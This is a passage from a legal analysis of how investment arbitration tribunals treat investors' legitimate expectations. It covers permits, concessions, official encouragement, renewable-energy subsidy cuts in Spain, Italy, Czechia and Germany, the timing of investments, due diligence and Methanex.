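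The *Metalclad* tribunal thought federal law gave the federal government authority over hazardous waste and limited the municipality to matters of construction. The federal officials were therefore explaining who had the power to decide, on a subject within their own responsibility. Venezuela's Ministry of Mines had also spoken about another authority's permit, but it was only predicting what another ministry would do.

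Investors still cite *Metalclad* for the point about reliance on officials, but it is a weak precedent because a court set aside its finding of unfair treatment. Mexico challenged the award in the Supreme Court of British Columbia because the arbitration had its legal seat in Vancouver. In 2001 the judge held that the arbitrators had relied on a duty of transparency that NAFTA's investment chapter did not contain. The judge let stand the finding that the governor's decree was an expropriation, so Metalclad kept most of its money, with interest running from a later date.

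### What a permit promises

A permit is a formal decision addressed to one holder, and in that sense it is more official than a letter, but it is a weaker promise about the future. A government that issues a permit authorizes an activity today, but doesn't usually undertake to authorize the next stage or to keep the permit in force whatever happens.

In mining, an exploration license lets a company drill, take samples and work out whether a deposit is worth developing. Extraction does far more damage and normally needs separate approvals, often after an environmental assessment. The government may want the exploration results so that it can decide whether to allow a mine. A company that finds a deposit worth developing therefore has a reason to apply for those approvals, and perhaps a right to a fair decision, but no promise that it will get them.

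A company with a concession to extract may still need other approvals. In *Eco Oro v. Colombia*, the company held a mining concession but had only applied for its environmental license. A majority of the tribunal still found a breach, according to IISD's *Majority in Eco Oro v. Colombia finds violation of minimum standard*.

The law under which an authority issues a permit also limits what the holder receives. For example, the statute may allow a regulator to suspend the permit after an accident or add conditions to it, and may set expiry dates and renewal rules. The state can still be liable if officials misuse those powers. Even in the very broad passage from *Tecmed*, the arbitrators wrote that an investor expects a state not to revoke permits "arbitrarily", which leaves room for revocation on proper grounds.

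A permit can better support a claim of legitimate expectations when other official documents supply details it omits. In *Tecmed*, a ten-year environmental declaration supplemented a one-year permit. Without that declaration, Mexico would have had a much better argument that the investor could expect to operate for only one year.

### A concession that was not enough: Mexico City's taxi app

A concession usually gives its holder more than a permit does, because the state entrusts a public service or resource to a company for a period of years. It may still be of little use if the company cannot prove what the state took away, as an award of March 2026 shows. The investors, one American and one Canadian, claimed $2.3 billion over a ten-year concession to replace Mexico City's taxi meters, according to UNCTAD's *ES Holdings and L1bre v. Mexico*. Their Mexican subsidiary, Lusad, was to install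 digital tablets in the taxis and provide a hailing app, under a system called L1bre.

News reports, including *Split Tribunal Rejects Taxicab App Developers' Claims Against Mexico* (Mealey's, 2026), describe the dispute as one about a canceled contract, which is what the investors argued. Mexico replied that it had never suspended the concession and that Lusad had abandoned it. Each side accused the other of forging documents.

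In ICSID's *ES Holdings and L1bre v. Mexico (I), Award of the Tribunal* (2026), the arbitrators agreed that the city had granted a concession in 2016, but a majority was not persuaded that the city had suspended it in 2018. The investors had produced two versions of each suspension letter, with different line spacing and visibly different signatures, and could not explain why. Lusad's representative had signed requests to the city in 2018 without mentioning a suspension, and Lusad did not mention one in a criminal complaint it filed in 2019.

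The majority also found that L1bre was not ready. The investors' software expert had examined the code on the phone but had no access to the servers behind it, so he could say only that the app would have worked. The investors pointed to a Goldman Sachs valuation of $2.43 billion from October 2018, but the bank had relied on the company's own information, and its report noted potential buyers' doubts about the project's early stage.

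The part of the award most relevant to other investors concerns Mi Taxi, a free app that the city later launched. The investors argued that it replaced L1bre. The majority answered that the city had never promised to stay out of the market. Under Mexico City's transport law, concessions of this kind created no exclusive rights, and Lusad's concession had a similar term. Mi Taxi was also optional and did not replace the meter, whereas the city had ordered taxi drivers to install L1bre. The majority dismissed every claim on the merits and ordered the investors to pay 60 percent of the arbitration costs.

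The third arbitrator strongly disagreed in *Dissenting Opinion of Arbitrator Charles Poncet* (Poncet, 2026). He began with the 2018 election, in which Claudia Sheinbaum, the winning candidate for mayor, had repeatedly promised to get rid of the tablets. He thought a new government may pursue such a policy but must pay compensation if it revokes a concession to do so. He criticized his colleagues for judging the letters by their appearance when the two sides' handwriting experts could not agree, and for drawing no conclusion from Mexico's failure to call the official whose name was on them. He also noted that Lusad had tested its system in 1,100 taxis, and thought that launching Mi Taxi was in itself close to an expropriation.

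Poncet's criticism of the evidence is somewhat convincing, especially about the missing witness, but less so about Mi Taxi. He described the "potential exclusivity" of L1bre as a defining feature, but the concession expressly withheld exclusivity. On the facts the majority accepted, the investors lost because they had not shown that the city took away anything it had granted. The majority therefore never had to decide whether a state can cancel a working concession without compensation.

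### Encouragement from officials

Officials often encourage a project long before anyone has assessed it. In *Bilcon v. Canada* (2015), Nova Scotia officials encouraged an American family business to develop a quarry and marine terminal at Whites Point, on the Bay of Fundy. The family planned to ship crushed stone to New York for about fifty years. A joint federal and provincial panel then recommended rejecting the project, mainly because it conflicted with "community core values", and ministers in both governments refused to approve it.

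A majority of the NAFTA tribunal found a breach, for reasons the Ontario judge Akbarali (2022) summarized in *Clayton et al. v. Attorney General of Canada*. The review panel had not given the investors reasonable notice of its approach to community values or a chance to respond to it. It had also failed to assess, as the law required, which of the project's other harmful effects would remain after mitigation. The majority also gave weight to the encouragement, because it had led the investors to spend years on an assessment they had no real chance of passing.

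Donald McRae, the arbitrator appointed by Canada, dissented. He thought the panel was entitled to consider the project's effect on the community, and that any mistake it made under Canadian law was a matter for the Canadian courts. He argued that the majority had turned a possible error of domestic law into a treaty breach, which would make future environmental panels more cautious about rejecting projects.

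His objection is serious, but the damages award partly addresses it. The investors asked for more than $440 million in lost profits and received $7 million. They had proved that Canada deprived them of a fair assessment, but not that a fair assessment would probably have led to approval. Akbarali refused to set the damages award aside. Encouragement and a flawed procedure together were thus enough to establish liability, but not to recover more than a small fraction of what the quarry might have earned.

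A Latvian fishing company won nothing in *Pildegovics v. Norway*, one of the cases reviewed by Poon and colleagues. The company caught snow crab in the Barents Sea and processed it at Båtsfjord, in northern Norway. Norway banned the catch in its own sector and fined the company's vessel. The company pointed to support from the local mayor and visiting politicians, but the tribunal held that their conduct created no expectation. That conduct came after the company had invested, when its boats worked mainly in Russian waters.

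The company also had emails from Norwegian authorities, but these concerned catches by Norwegian vessels and the landing of crab in Norway, not whether a Latvian boat could catch it there. Inspectors had accepted the company's forms without asking where the crab came from, but this did not support its case either, because most crab came from the Russian sector at the time. Officials do not necessarily approve something by failing to object to it, particularly if they don't know it is happening.

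### Political speech and policy labels

Political speech ranks lowest because politicians address it to the public, usually to win support. A president who tells a conference that the country is open for business describes a policy without saying whether a particular project will get a permit or how long the policy will last.

Written policy documents may be no better if they only describe the government's plans. In *Orazul v. Argentina*, a Spanish company said it had lost up to $667 million because Argentina never reversed changes to electricity regulation that it had called "temporary". As Poon and colleagues report, the majority held that the label was not a specific promise to restore the old system. The company had also bought its power plants in December 2003, when it knew the market was unstable. The dissenting arbitrator thought an expectation arose from the repeated use of "transitory"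 and from an official energy plan with a transition period ending in December 2006. The dates make this argument stronger than a slogan would, but a planned timetable doesn't guarantee that the government will meet it.

Political speech can be more useful to an investor as evidence of motive than as a promise. Poncet used Sheinbaum's campaign statements to infer why the city acted as it did. He did not treat them as a promise to the investors, who opposed what she was promising. Likewise, if a minister said that a project must close before the election, an investor might use that statement to show that safety reasons given later were a pretext. For this purpose, the minister would need some influence over the decision, but not the authority to bind the state.

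### Can public encouragement alone bind a state?

The best argument for investors starts from the fact that governments encourage investment because encouragement works. Officials know more than outsiders about their own plans, and they want companies to act on what they say. If the state can gain a factory, jobs and tax revenue this way and then disown its officials' words, those it persuaded bear the losses when it changes its mind. The tribunal in *Gold Reserve v. Venezuela* (2014) gave this argument some legal support when it wrote, in a passage reproduced by Bianchi, that expectations may arise from "the constant behavior and/or promises" of a public administration. The "and/or" suggests that a long, consistent course of conduct could be enough without an express promise.

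States have a strong reply that general encouragement has no definite content. A statement that the government welcomes mining does not specify a site, conditions or a duration, so a tribunal that enforced it would have to write those terms itself. The ICSID tribunal in *Crystallex* avoided this problem by requiring, in a phrase from an earlier award against Moldova, "exact identification of the origin of the expectation". There is also a democratic objection that voters can replace a government that favors an industry, but would lose much of that choice if every ministerial speech created a right to compensation. A company that wants firmer protection can ask for a letter or a contract before it invests.

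The states' argument is stronger when encouragement is general. None of the awards discussed here gave an investor a protected right to a project because of encouragement alone. *Bilcon* comes closest, but the breach in that case depended on how Canada conducted the assessment. *Gold Reserve* leaves open a claim based on years of consistent conduct, but that conduct would have to come from officials with real control over the project and point to a reasonably clear result.

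These claims fail more because most encouragement is general than because officials give it in public. The joint declaration in *Tecmed* was also public, but it concerned one named landfill and the conditions for closing it. A minister who announces at a press conference that a named plant may operate until a certain date gives its owner a much better claim than a minister who writes privately that the government values the industry.

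## When subsidies in general legislation create expectations

As a basis for investors' expectations, a subsidy law falls somewhere between a signed letter and a minister's speech. It applies to anyone who qualifies, so no particular investor receives a promise. But it may fix an exact price for a set number of years, which is more definite than most of what officials write to individual companies.

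Tribunals have faced this problem most often in renewable energy. Several European governments offered feed-in tariffs (guaranteed prices for a set period) in the 2000s and cut them after the financial crisis, and investors sued under the Energy Charter Treaty. *Recent Trends in Investment Arbitration Concerning Legitimate Expectations* (Farnelli, 2021) reports 122 cases under that treaty by December 2020, including 43 against Spain, 10 against Italy and 6 against Czechia. Spain has lost most of its cases, but the tribunals' reasons differed too much for these losses to establish that a subsidy law is a promise.

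### What Spain offered

Spain's Electricity Sector Law of 1997 created a "special regime" for renewable energy. Under the law, producers were to earn a reasonable return, judged against the cost of money in the capital markets, but the law did not specify a rate. The government set the prices by royal decree, a regulation that ranks below a law.

Royal Decree 661/2007, of May 2007, was the most generous. The *Final Award* (2016) in *Charanne v. Spain*, the first of the Spanish cases to be decided, sets out its terms. A solar photovoltaic plant of between 100 kilowatts and 10 megawatts would receive 41.75 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 25 years and 33.4 cents after that, with yearly adjustments for inflation. The initial rate was roughly ten times the wholesale price of electricity. To qualify, the owner had to finish the plant on time and enter it in an official register.

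Investors and Spain argued most about Article 44.3. Under it, the government would review the tariffs in 2010 and every four years after that, always guaranteeing a reasonable return, but revisions of the regulated tariff would "not affect" plants already running by a certain date. The owner of a working plant could easily conclude that its own tariff was safe. Three months before the decree, Spain's energy regulator had likewise recommended incentives that stayed stable and predictable throughout a plant's life.

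There were also warnings. Spain's Supreme Court held in 2005 that the government could change the payment system as long as it respected the 1997 law, and in 2006 that producers had no "frozen right" to an unchanged system. A brochure from the industry ministry, *The Sun Can Be Yours*, gave examples of plants earning between 7.11 and 9.58 percent, but did not say that the tariff would never change.

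### The tariff deficit and the cuts

The decree attracted far more investment than the government had planned. Spain wanted about 371 megawatts of solar photovoltaic capacity and had reached 91 percent of that by the end of August 2007. The government gave developers another year to register, and by the end of 2008 Spain had more than 3,000 megawatts.

Spain's government kept regulated electricity prices below the regulated costs of the system, and the difference, known as the tariff deficit, built up as debt. Renewable subsidies accounted for a significant part of those costs (Yu 2024, *Disentangling Legal Stability from Legitimate Expectations*). From 2010, Spain cut the subsidies in stages.

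| Year | Measure | Effect on existing plants |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Royal Decree 1565/2010 | Ended the photovoltaic tariff after year 25; a 2011 law moved the limit to year 30 |
| 2010 | Royal Decree-Law 14/2010 | Capped the hours each year for which a photovoltaic plant could earn the tariff, and added a charge for grid access |
| 2012 | Law 15/2012 | Imposed a 7 percent levy on generators' income |
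| 2013 | Royal Decree-Law 9/2013 and Law 24/2013 | Abolished the special regime and replaced its tariffs and premiums with a "reasonable return" |
| 2014 | Royal Decree 413/2014 and Order IET/1045/2014 | Set the formula and the rate for that return |

The rate was 7.398 percent before tax, as IISD notes in its summary of *RWE v. Spain*. Spain took the average yield on its ten-year bonds, 4.398 percent, and added three percentage points. With corporate tax at 25 percent, the rate comes to about 5.5 percent after tax. Investors said the returns of around 7 percent in the government's earlier planning were after tax. If so, the rate was about 1.5 percentage points below those returns, a gap that the pre-tax figure hides.

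A plant could earn less than 7.398 percent. Spain applied the rate to the costs of a standard, efficient plant, so an owner who had spent more than the standard earned less. The formula also covered the plant's whole regulatory life, including the years before 2013. If a plant had earned more than the new rate in those years, Spain paid it less in later ones, which investors called a clawback.

### Three approaches to a general law

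Fan (2025), in *Climate-Related Investment Arbitration*, sorts the tribunals' views on general legislation into three approaches. Under a restrained approach, general legislation is not a specific commitment and can't create a legitimate expectation of stability. Under a middle approach, the state can change the law within an "acceptable margin". Under the most expansive approach, a law designed to attract investment, together with consistent assurances, is a commitment.

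*Charanne* is the leading example of restraint. The claimants, a Dutch and a Luxembourg company, held shares in a business with 34 Spanish photovoltaic plants and challenged only the 2010 cuts. They argued that the decrees applied to a small, identifiable group of producers and so amounted to a specific commitment. The tribunal disagreed, reasoning that protecting the tariff would have had the same effect as a stabilization clause, which Spain had never signed. The brochure did not help the claimants, because it contained no statement that the tariff would stay the same for the life of a plant. Entry in the register did not help them either, because the tribunal saw it as an administrative requirement for selling electricity under the scheme.

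The *Charanne* tribunal still held that investors can always expect a state not to change the rules unreasonably, disproportionately or against the public interest. A change is proportionate if it is not capricious or unnecessary and does not "suddenly and unpredictably eliminate the essential characteristics" of the existing system. The 2010 cuts passed this test because producers kept a guaranteed tariff and priority access to the grid. The thirty-year limit cost them little, since the tribunal was not convinced that the plants would last longer, and most of the land leases ran for only 25 years. The investors received no compensation, though one of the three arbitrators, Guido Santiago Tawil, dissented on legitimate expectations.

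The tribunal in *Eiser v. Spain* (2017) took roughly the middle approach. A British and a Luxembourg company had invested in three solar plants that used mirrors to concentrate sunlight. They challenged Spain's later reforms, including the new subsidy system of 2013 and 2014. The tribunal accepted that Spain could change its subsidies, but held that the Energy Charter Treaty protected the essential features of a system on which investors had relied for long-term projects. Spain had replaced that system with a very different one that ignored what the plants had actually cost and how much their owners had borrowed. The investors had lost nearly all the value of their investment. The tribunal awarded them €128 million, ending what *Spain’s Winning Streak in ECT Arbitration on Renewable Energy* (Verburg, 2017) described as a run of Spanish victories.

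Spain never had to pay under that award. In June 2020 an ICSID committee annulled it because the investors' appointed arbitrator, Stanimir Alexandrov, had not disclosed his professional relationship with their damages expert. The committee did not decide that the tribunal had misread the treaty, so other tribunals can still find the reasoning in *Eiser* persuasive.

*9REN v. Spain* (2019) is a clearer example of the expansive approach. The tribunal required a clear and specific commitment, but accepted that a state could make one in a regulation meant to attract investment. It found Article 44.3 of the decree specific enough and ordered Spain to pay about €41.8 million. A Transnational Dispute Management digest of the case describes the decree as having guaranteed premium rates for the lifetime of a plant.

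In *Masdar v. Spain* (2018), the investor had letters from the Spanish authorities as well as the decree. Masdar, a Dutch company with an Abu Dhabi parent, had invested in three solar thermal plants. The letters, sent to the companies that ran the plants, confirmed that each named plant qualified for the 2007 terms for its operating life. The tribunal awarded Masdar €64.5 million. It discussed whether general legislation would have been enough, but did not need to decide, because it could hardly imagine a more specific commitment than those letters. *Masdar* is therefore weaker support for investors who have only a statute than its result suggests.

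### Why tribunals disagreed about the same decree

The tribunals disagreed partly because Article 44.3 has two plausible readings. Investors said it would be pointless to exempt a plant from the four-yearly reviews if the government could cut its tariff in another way a month later. Spain replied that the exemption covered only those reviews. It also argued that a royal decree could not promise more than the 1997 law it implemented, or prevent parliament from passing a new law.

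The investors' reading is more natural for a simple tariff cut. Spain's argument is stronger for measures the article did not mention, such as a levy on all generators. It is also stronger on what a careful investor should have expected from the system as a whole, since the 1997 law promised nothing more definite than a reasonable return.

The tribunals also judged different measures. *Charanne* concerned those of 2010, which trimmed the tariff, while most later tribunals considered the reforms of 2013 and 2014, which abolished it. Soriano Llobera and Garcia Cueto, in *PV Solar Investors Versus the Kingdom of Spain*, therefore predicted that *Charanne* would have limited impact. The two best-known awards, *Charanne* and *Eiser*, are fairly easy to reconcile. A tribunal that applied the *Charanne* test to the later reforms could well have found that Spain had eliminated the system's essential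 characteristics, which is close to what the *Eiser* tribunal decided.

The date of the investment mattered too. Spain won *Isolux v. Spain* (2016) even though the tribunal considered the later reforms, but Isolux had invested in late 2012, after Spain had cut the subsidies several times.

The size of an award depended most on whether the tribunal thought the law had promised a fixed tariff or only a reasonable return. An investor promised the tariff can claim the whole difference between the old payments and the new ones, while an investor promised a reasonable return can claim only the amount by which its return falls below that level. In *PV Investors v. Spain* (2020), the tribunal rejected the claim to the old tariffs but accepted an alternative claim based on a reasonable return. It awarded €91.1 million, a small fraction of what the investors had sought.

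Other tribunals objected mainly to the clawback. In *Eurus v. Spain*, a Japanese company that owned wind farms failed to show that Spain had to keep the old subsidies. But the majority held, more narrowly, that Spain could not cut a plant's future payments to offset higher amounts it had lawfully earned in the past. ICSID refused in 2025 to annul the award, as Strategic Energy reported in *Spain loses another international arbitration over retroactive cuts to renewables* (2025). A federal judge in Washington has since entered judgment against Spain for more than €106 million, according to Law360's *Spain Ordered To Pay Blasket Over €106M In Energy Dispute*. Whether investors can enforce such awards inside the European Union is a separate dispute.

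Many of Spain's defeats therefore do not mean that it had promised to keep the tariff, but some do. NextEra, an American company, won more than €290 million partly because Spain had breached the company's legitimate expectations, according to PV Tech's *Spain ordered to pay €290m-plus over subsidy u-turn*.

### Italy's contracts

Solar investors in Italy received documents that were more specific to them than a Spanish royal decree. Between 2005 and 2013 Italy issued five decrees called *Conto Energia* ("energy account"), which offered solar plants a tariff for twenty years. Once a plant was connected to the grid, a state-owned company, the GSE, wrote to the plant's owner to confirm the tariff. The GSE and the owner then signed a contract that named the plant, the price and the twenty-year term.

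In 2014 Italy reduced the tariffs for plants larger than 200 kilowatts. Owners could accept lower payments spread over 24 years, lower payments at first and higher ones later, or an immediate cut of 6 to 8 percent. The reform was much milder than Spain's, and Italy's Constitutional Court and the EU's Court of Justice both accepted it.

Tribunals still disagreed about the contracts. A majority in *Greentech v. Italy* (2018) treated the decrees, letters and contracts together as a promise of a fixed tariff for twenty years, and awarded €11.9 million. The tribunal in *CEF Energia v. Italy* (2019) awarded €9.6 million, but those in *Belenergia v. Italy* (2019) and *SunReserve v. Italy* (2020) dismissed similar claims.

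Italy could argue that the GSE signed the same standard contract with every qualifying producer, so the contracts merely applied a general scheme that the legislature could amend. Investors could answer that Italy chose to set a price and a term in a contract with each of them, when it could have relied on the decrees alone. The investors' argument seems better to me than the equivalent argument in Spain, though much depends on whether the contract itself allowed later changes.

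The claimants in *Blusun v. Italy* (2016) had no such contract. A Belgian company and two individuals claimed about €188 million after their planned 120-megawatt solar project in Puglia, in southern Italy, failed. In 2011 Italy had restricted tariffs for large plants on farmland, after a court ruling created doubts about the permits. The tribunal held that a state need not grant subsidies or keep them unchanged unless it has made a specific commitment. In a passage that Yu reproduces, it added that a state that changes its subsidies must do so "in a manner which is not disproportionate to the aim of the legislative amendment", and must consider investors who have already committed substantial resources. The tribunal found that Italy had met this standard and that the project had failed largely for lack of financing, and it dismissed the claim.

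### Czechia's solar levy

A 2005 Czech law offered producers tariffs that would let them recover their investment within fifteen years. The price of solar panels then fell much faster than the regulator could lower the tariff for new plants, so developers rushed to build. Late in 2010, parliament imposed a 26 percent levy on tariff revenue from electricity produced between 2011 and 2013 by plants that had opened in 2009 and 2010.

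The tribunal in *Antaris v. Czech Republic* (2018) took a generous view of what counts as a commitment. It accepted that a bill, official reports and a former minister's remarks in a newspaper, all of which presented stability as a goal, could create legitimate expectations. But a majority still dismissed the claim. The German investors had entered the market in 2010, when the government was already discussing how to stop the boom, and Yu notes that the tribunal saw no evidence of due diligence.

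In *Wirtgen v. Czech Republic* (2017), the majority concluded that Czech law had guaranteed a fifteen-year payback and a return of about 7 percent, not a fixed amount of revenue. The investors still had both guarantees after the levy, so they lost too.

### A cut from 9 percent to 7 percent

Suppose a solar plant costs €10 million and, under the tariff in force when it opens, earns 9 percent a year before tax over 25 years. That requires net income of about €1.02 million a year. The government then cuts the tariff from the first year, reducing the return to 7 percent, or about €858,000 a year. The owner loses about €160,000 a year. Discounted at 7 percent, the loss over 25 years is worth about €1.9 million today.

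The law fixed the tariff for 25 years and mentioned a "reasonable return" without giving a rate. The owner registered the plant but has no letter or contract.

| Approach | How a tribunal would probably reason | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained | The law was not a specific commitment, and the cut kept a guaranteed tariff | None |
| Acceptable margin | A return of 7 percent is probably still reasonable | Probably none |
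| Expansive | The law promised the tariff itself in order to attract investment | About €1.9 million |

The middle result depends heavily on what rate of return the tribunal considers reasonable. If it decided on 8 percent, the owner could recover the difference between 8 and 7 percent, about €0.9 million, which is why expert witnesses in these cases argue at length over a single percentage point.

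Borrowing makes the same cut much more serious for shareholders. If the owner had borrowed €7 million of the cost at 5 percent, repayable over 25 years, the shareholders' return would fall from about 17 percent to about 11 percent. With a larger loan or a deeper cut, the plant might be unable to pay its lenders even if it still earned a positive return on its total cost. This helps to explain how the *Eiser* investors could lose nearly everything under a system that promised a reasonable return, although a state can fairly answer that it never promised to make every loan affordable.

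### *Micula* and individual certificates

*Micula v. Romania* (2013) tested the same problem with food factories instead of power plants. In 1998 Romania offered tax and customs exemptions to companies that invested in poor regions. The Micula brothers, who were Swedish citizens, built a food and drinks business in one of those regions, and their companies received certificates confirming that they qualified. The incentives there were due to last until April 2009, but Romania withdrew most of them in February 2005 because they conflicted with the state aid rules it had to meet before joining the European Union.

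The tribunal started from a principle that favored Romania. Farnelli quotes its statement that "investors must expect that the legislation will change" unless the state has given them some assurance of stability. The majority found such an assurance in the combination of the incentive law, its purpose of attracting investment to particular regions for a fixed period, and the certificates that applied the offer to each company. It accepted that Romania had good reasons for joining the EU and changing its law. But it found that Romania had kept the investors' obligations to maintain their businesses while removing most of the benefits, and had not told them in time that the incentives would end. The majority awarded about 376 million Romanian lei, then worth roughly $116 million, plus interest. Georges Abi-Saab dissented.

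The certificates resemble the Spanish register entries, which the *Charanne* tribunal dismissed as an administrative formality, but they are more specific about the future. A certificate ties a named company to a scheme with a fixed end date, whereas a register entry merely allows a plant to sell electricity. The letters in *Masdar* were more specific still, because they referred to the operating life of each plant.

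### Two awards on German offshore wind

Germany replaced the procedure through which developers of wind farms in the German North Sea hoped to get permission to build, so they lost more than a favorable price. The most recent award went against them. Mainstream, an Irish developer, applied in June and July 2008 for permission to build three wind farms with about 226 turbines. In 2012 Germany changed its rules, which delayed permission indefinitely. A 2017 law then canceled any rights arising from the applications and introduced competitive tenders, with limited protection for existing projects.

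Wind power investors claimed €353 million from Germany, according to *Tribunal Dismisses Wind Power Investors’ 353M Euro Claim Against Germany* (Mealey's, 2026). They said they had expected approval, a grid connection and economic incentives. In ICSID's *Mainstream Renewable Power Ltd and others v Federal Republic of Germany* (2026), the tribunal considered whether Germany had made a specific commitment on each of these points, and whether its laws and policies as a whole amounted to such a commitment. It unanimously found no breach of fair and equitable treatment and no expropriation, although it said the investors had lost almost all the value of their initial investment. Each side paid its own legal costs.

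The investors' position was weaker than that of a company with a working plant. They had applied for consent but had not received it, and a wind farm earns nothing from a feed-in tariff until it produces electricity. They had also spent money on a process whose result depended on a later official decision, much like a mining company that is still exploring.

But a different tribunal had ruled against Germany over the same reforms seventeen months earlier. In *Strabag v. Germany*, it found that the changes had breached an Austrian construction group's legitimate expectations and gradually expropriated its projects, as IISD's *First ICSID award against Germany* (2025) reports. The tribunal awarded €240 million. *Germany Faces €334M Wind Energy Arbitration Award In DC* (Sullivan, 2025) gives a higher figure of €334.5 million, which probably includes interest. Germany's application to annul the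 award was still pending when Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025) went to press.

The *Mainstream* tribunal had the *Strabag* award before it but reached the opposite result. One of its members, Antolín Fernández Antuña, thought the tribunal had no jurisdiction over a dispute within the European Union, but agreed with his colleagues on the merits. In his opinion, Germany had lawfully used its regulatory powers to expand wind energy more effectively. On that reasoning, a state may abandon projects it once encouraged in order to pursue the same policy by better means.

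## What the investor must have known, checked and relied on

Isolux lost its case against Spain partly because it had invested after several subsidy cuts, while some companies that had invested earlier won. Even a clear promise protects only an investor that relied on it when investing and had no good reason to doubt it. Tribunals therefore look at when the investor committed its money, what it checked, what it knew about the risks and whether it followed the law.

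### The date of the investment

Investment treaties do not say when an expectation must exist. Arbitrators usually choose the date of the investment, because an assurance can't have persuaded a company to spend money it had already spent. In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), a dispute over three gas distributors, the tribunal tied an investor's expectations to the conditions the state offered "at the time of the investment". The passage appears in a 2009 survey of the awards by Schreuer and Kriebaum, in *At What Time Must Legitimate Expectations Exist?*

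Under the same rule, an investor must accept the law in force when it invested. The tribunal in *GAMI v. Mexico* (2004) said it had no mandate to judge laws older than the investment and could judge only how Mexico had applied them to the investor.

Two investors can therefore have different claims over the same measure. Poon and colleagues explain that the majority in *Orazul v. Argentina* distinguished Orazul, which had bought its power plants after the crisis, from earlier investors who had bought theirs under the favorable rules of the 1990s. The dissenting arbitrator agreed on the date but thought Argentina had recovered strongly by then, and disagreed with the majority about what a buyer should have concluded from conditions at the time.

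The tribunal in *Duke Energy v. Ecuador* (2008) assessed the expectations of the two claimants separately, as of different dates. Electroquil, a local power company, signed contracts in 1995 and 1996 to sell electricity to a state utility, and the finance ministry promised to guarantee payment under the second. Duke Energy, an American company, bought into Electroquil in 1998. It already knew about late payments and heavy fines, so it asked the state for guarantees before investing. The tribunal held that Ecuador had treated Electroquil unfairly by failing to put the payment guarantee into effect. But it gave no weight to agreements the parties signed more than two years after Duke invested.

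### Money committed in stages

Many investors commit their money in stages. Sempra, an American energy company, bought its interest in two Argentine gas distributors in three steps, paying $48.5 million in April 1996, $42.4 million in March 1998 and $159.4 million in October 2000. If a tribunal considered only what Sempra knew in April 1996, it would ignore everything the company learned between then and October 2000, when it spent nearly two-thirds of the money.

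Schreuer and Kriebaum argue that tribunals should examine each of the investor's major decisions separately, and a tribunal in a later claim against Czechia adopted their approach. This can help either the investor or the state. An assurance given in 1999 would come too late to protect a purchase made in 1996, but it could protect one made in 2000. A warning given in 1999 would weaken the claim for the later purchase but would not affect the claim for the earlier one.

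A company may have had different reasons for spending money in different years, so its reliance may need to be assessed at more than one date. A state might object that tribunals usually treat a project's licenses, loans and contracts as a single investment, which should then have a single date. But tribunals developed that idea to decide whether they had jurisdiction over the whole project.

### Actual reliance

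The assurance must have affected the decision to invest. The *Parkerings* tribunal looked for an assurance "that the investor took into account in making the investment", as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Bilcon of Delaware et. al v. Canada*. On that wording, the assurance need not have been the only reason for investing.

The best evidence is documents from the time of the decision, such as board papers, financial models and loan agreements. A project's design can also be evidence. In *ACF Renewable Energy v. Bulgaria*, the law guaranteed that the grid would take all of a solar plant's output. Relying on that guarantee, the developer installed solar modules whose full output exceeded the capacity of the plant's inverters, which convert the current for the grid. A construction decision like that is more convincing than testimony given years later that the law was important.

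Bulgaria objected that ACF, a Maltese company, was relying on the expectations of its shareholders and lenders. The tribunal accepted the shareholders' expectations as the company's own, according to Poon and colleagues. It used the lenders' expectations as evidence of what an investor could reasonably have believed. This is practical because a company that exists only to own a plant may have no staff to form a separate view.

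### Checking the law

Due diligence is the inquiry a careful investor makes before committing money. It normally covers the relevant laws, court rulings and pending proposals for change. In Spain, for example, it would have revealed Supreme Court rulings that producers had no right to an unchanged subsidy system.

Legal advice helped the investors in *Kruck v. Spain*, another solar case. Spain argued that they had not checked the law carefully enough and had produced no due diligence report. The investors answered that they had consulted several legal advisers. The tribunal found that both Kruck and the bank that financed the projects had relied on a Spanish lawyer (Ali, 2022, *Tribunal finds Spain's changes to its regulatory regime to have violated investors'*). It held Spain liable because abolishing the incentives was unreasonable toward investors who had already committed significant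 capital.

Weak evidence of due diligence does not always defeat a claim. In another case over Spain's 2007 decree, the majority accepted that the investors had done enough, although a dissenting arbitrator saw no evidence of this in the record. In *MTD v. Chile* (2004), the investor's poor checks only reduced its damages. Chile's Foreign Investment Commission had signed a contract for a Malaysian company's building project on land not zoned for it. The tribunal held Chile liable because one authority had approved a project that another would not permit. But it made the company bear half its losses, because the company had taken risks that a more careful investor would have avoided.

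An investor's failure to check damages its claim most when a check would have revealed the risk that later caused the loss, such as the plans to curb the Czech solar boom in *Antaris*.

### Political and scientific controversy: *Methanex*

An investor may also need to consider disputes that have not yet changed the law. The best-known example is *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a NAFTA case about the gasoline additive MTBE.

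Methanex, a Canadian company, was the world's largest producer of methanol, an ingredient of the gasoline additive MTBE. It never made or sold MTBE itself. Refiners used MTBE because federal rules required oxygen in some fuels to reduce air pollution. But MTBE dissolves easily in water, and it was leaking from underground storage tanks and pipelines into California's groundwater.

In 1997 California ordered a study of the gasoline additive MTBE from the University of California. More than 60 researchers contributed to the report, which appeared in November 1998. They found that MTBE did not significantly improve air quality compared with cleaner gasoline made without such additives. They estimated its net cost at $1 billion to $3 billion a year, mainly from water treatment, higher fuel prices and lower fuel efficiency. They advised the state to consider phasing it out over several years,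 because an immediate ban would disrupt gasoline supplies. At public hearings in February 1999, 69 of the 109 people who testified favored a ban and 23 opposed it. In March, Governor Gray Davis ordered the removal of MTBE from gasoline by the end of 2002.

Methanex claimed about $970 million. It argued that Davis wanted to help Archer Daniels Midland, an American producer of the rival additive ethanol. Archer Daniels Midland had contributed to his campaign and hosted a dinner for him in August 1998. Methanex also argued that California should have dealt with the leaking tanks instead.

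The NAFTA tribunal's *Final Award of the Tribunal on Jurisdiction and Merits* rejected this account. The tribunal found that California had acted to protect its water, not to harm foreign methanol producers. It concluded that it lacked jurisdiction because the ban did not "relate to" Methanex, as NAFTA required, and that Methanex's claims would have failed anyway.

On expropriation, the Methanex tribunal held that a non-discriminatory regulation, adopted for a public purpose and with due process, requires no compensation unless the government gave the investor a specific commitment not to regulate in that way. Methanex had no such commitment, and nobody had made special representations to bring it into the market. When it entered the country, it was "widely known, if not notorious" that governments there monitored chemicals and often restricted them. The market for MTBE existed because of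 that kind of regulation, and Methanex employed lobbyists to take part in the process.

The tribunal discussed FET separately from that passage, mostly in terms of discrimination. But the passage's reasoning also applies to FET, because what an investor knows about an industry affects what it can reasonably expect.

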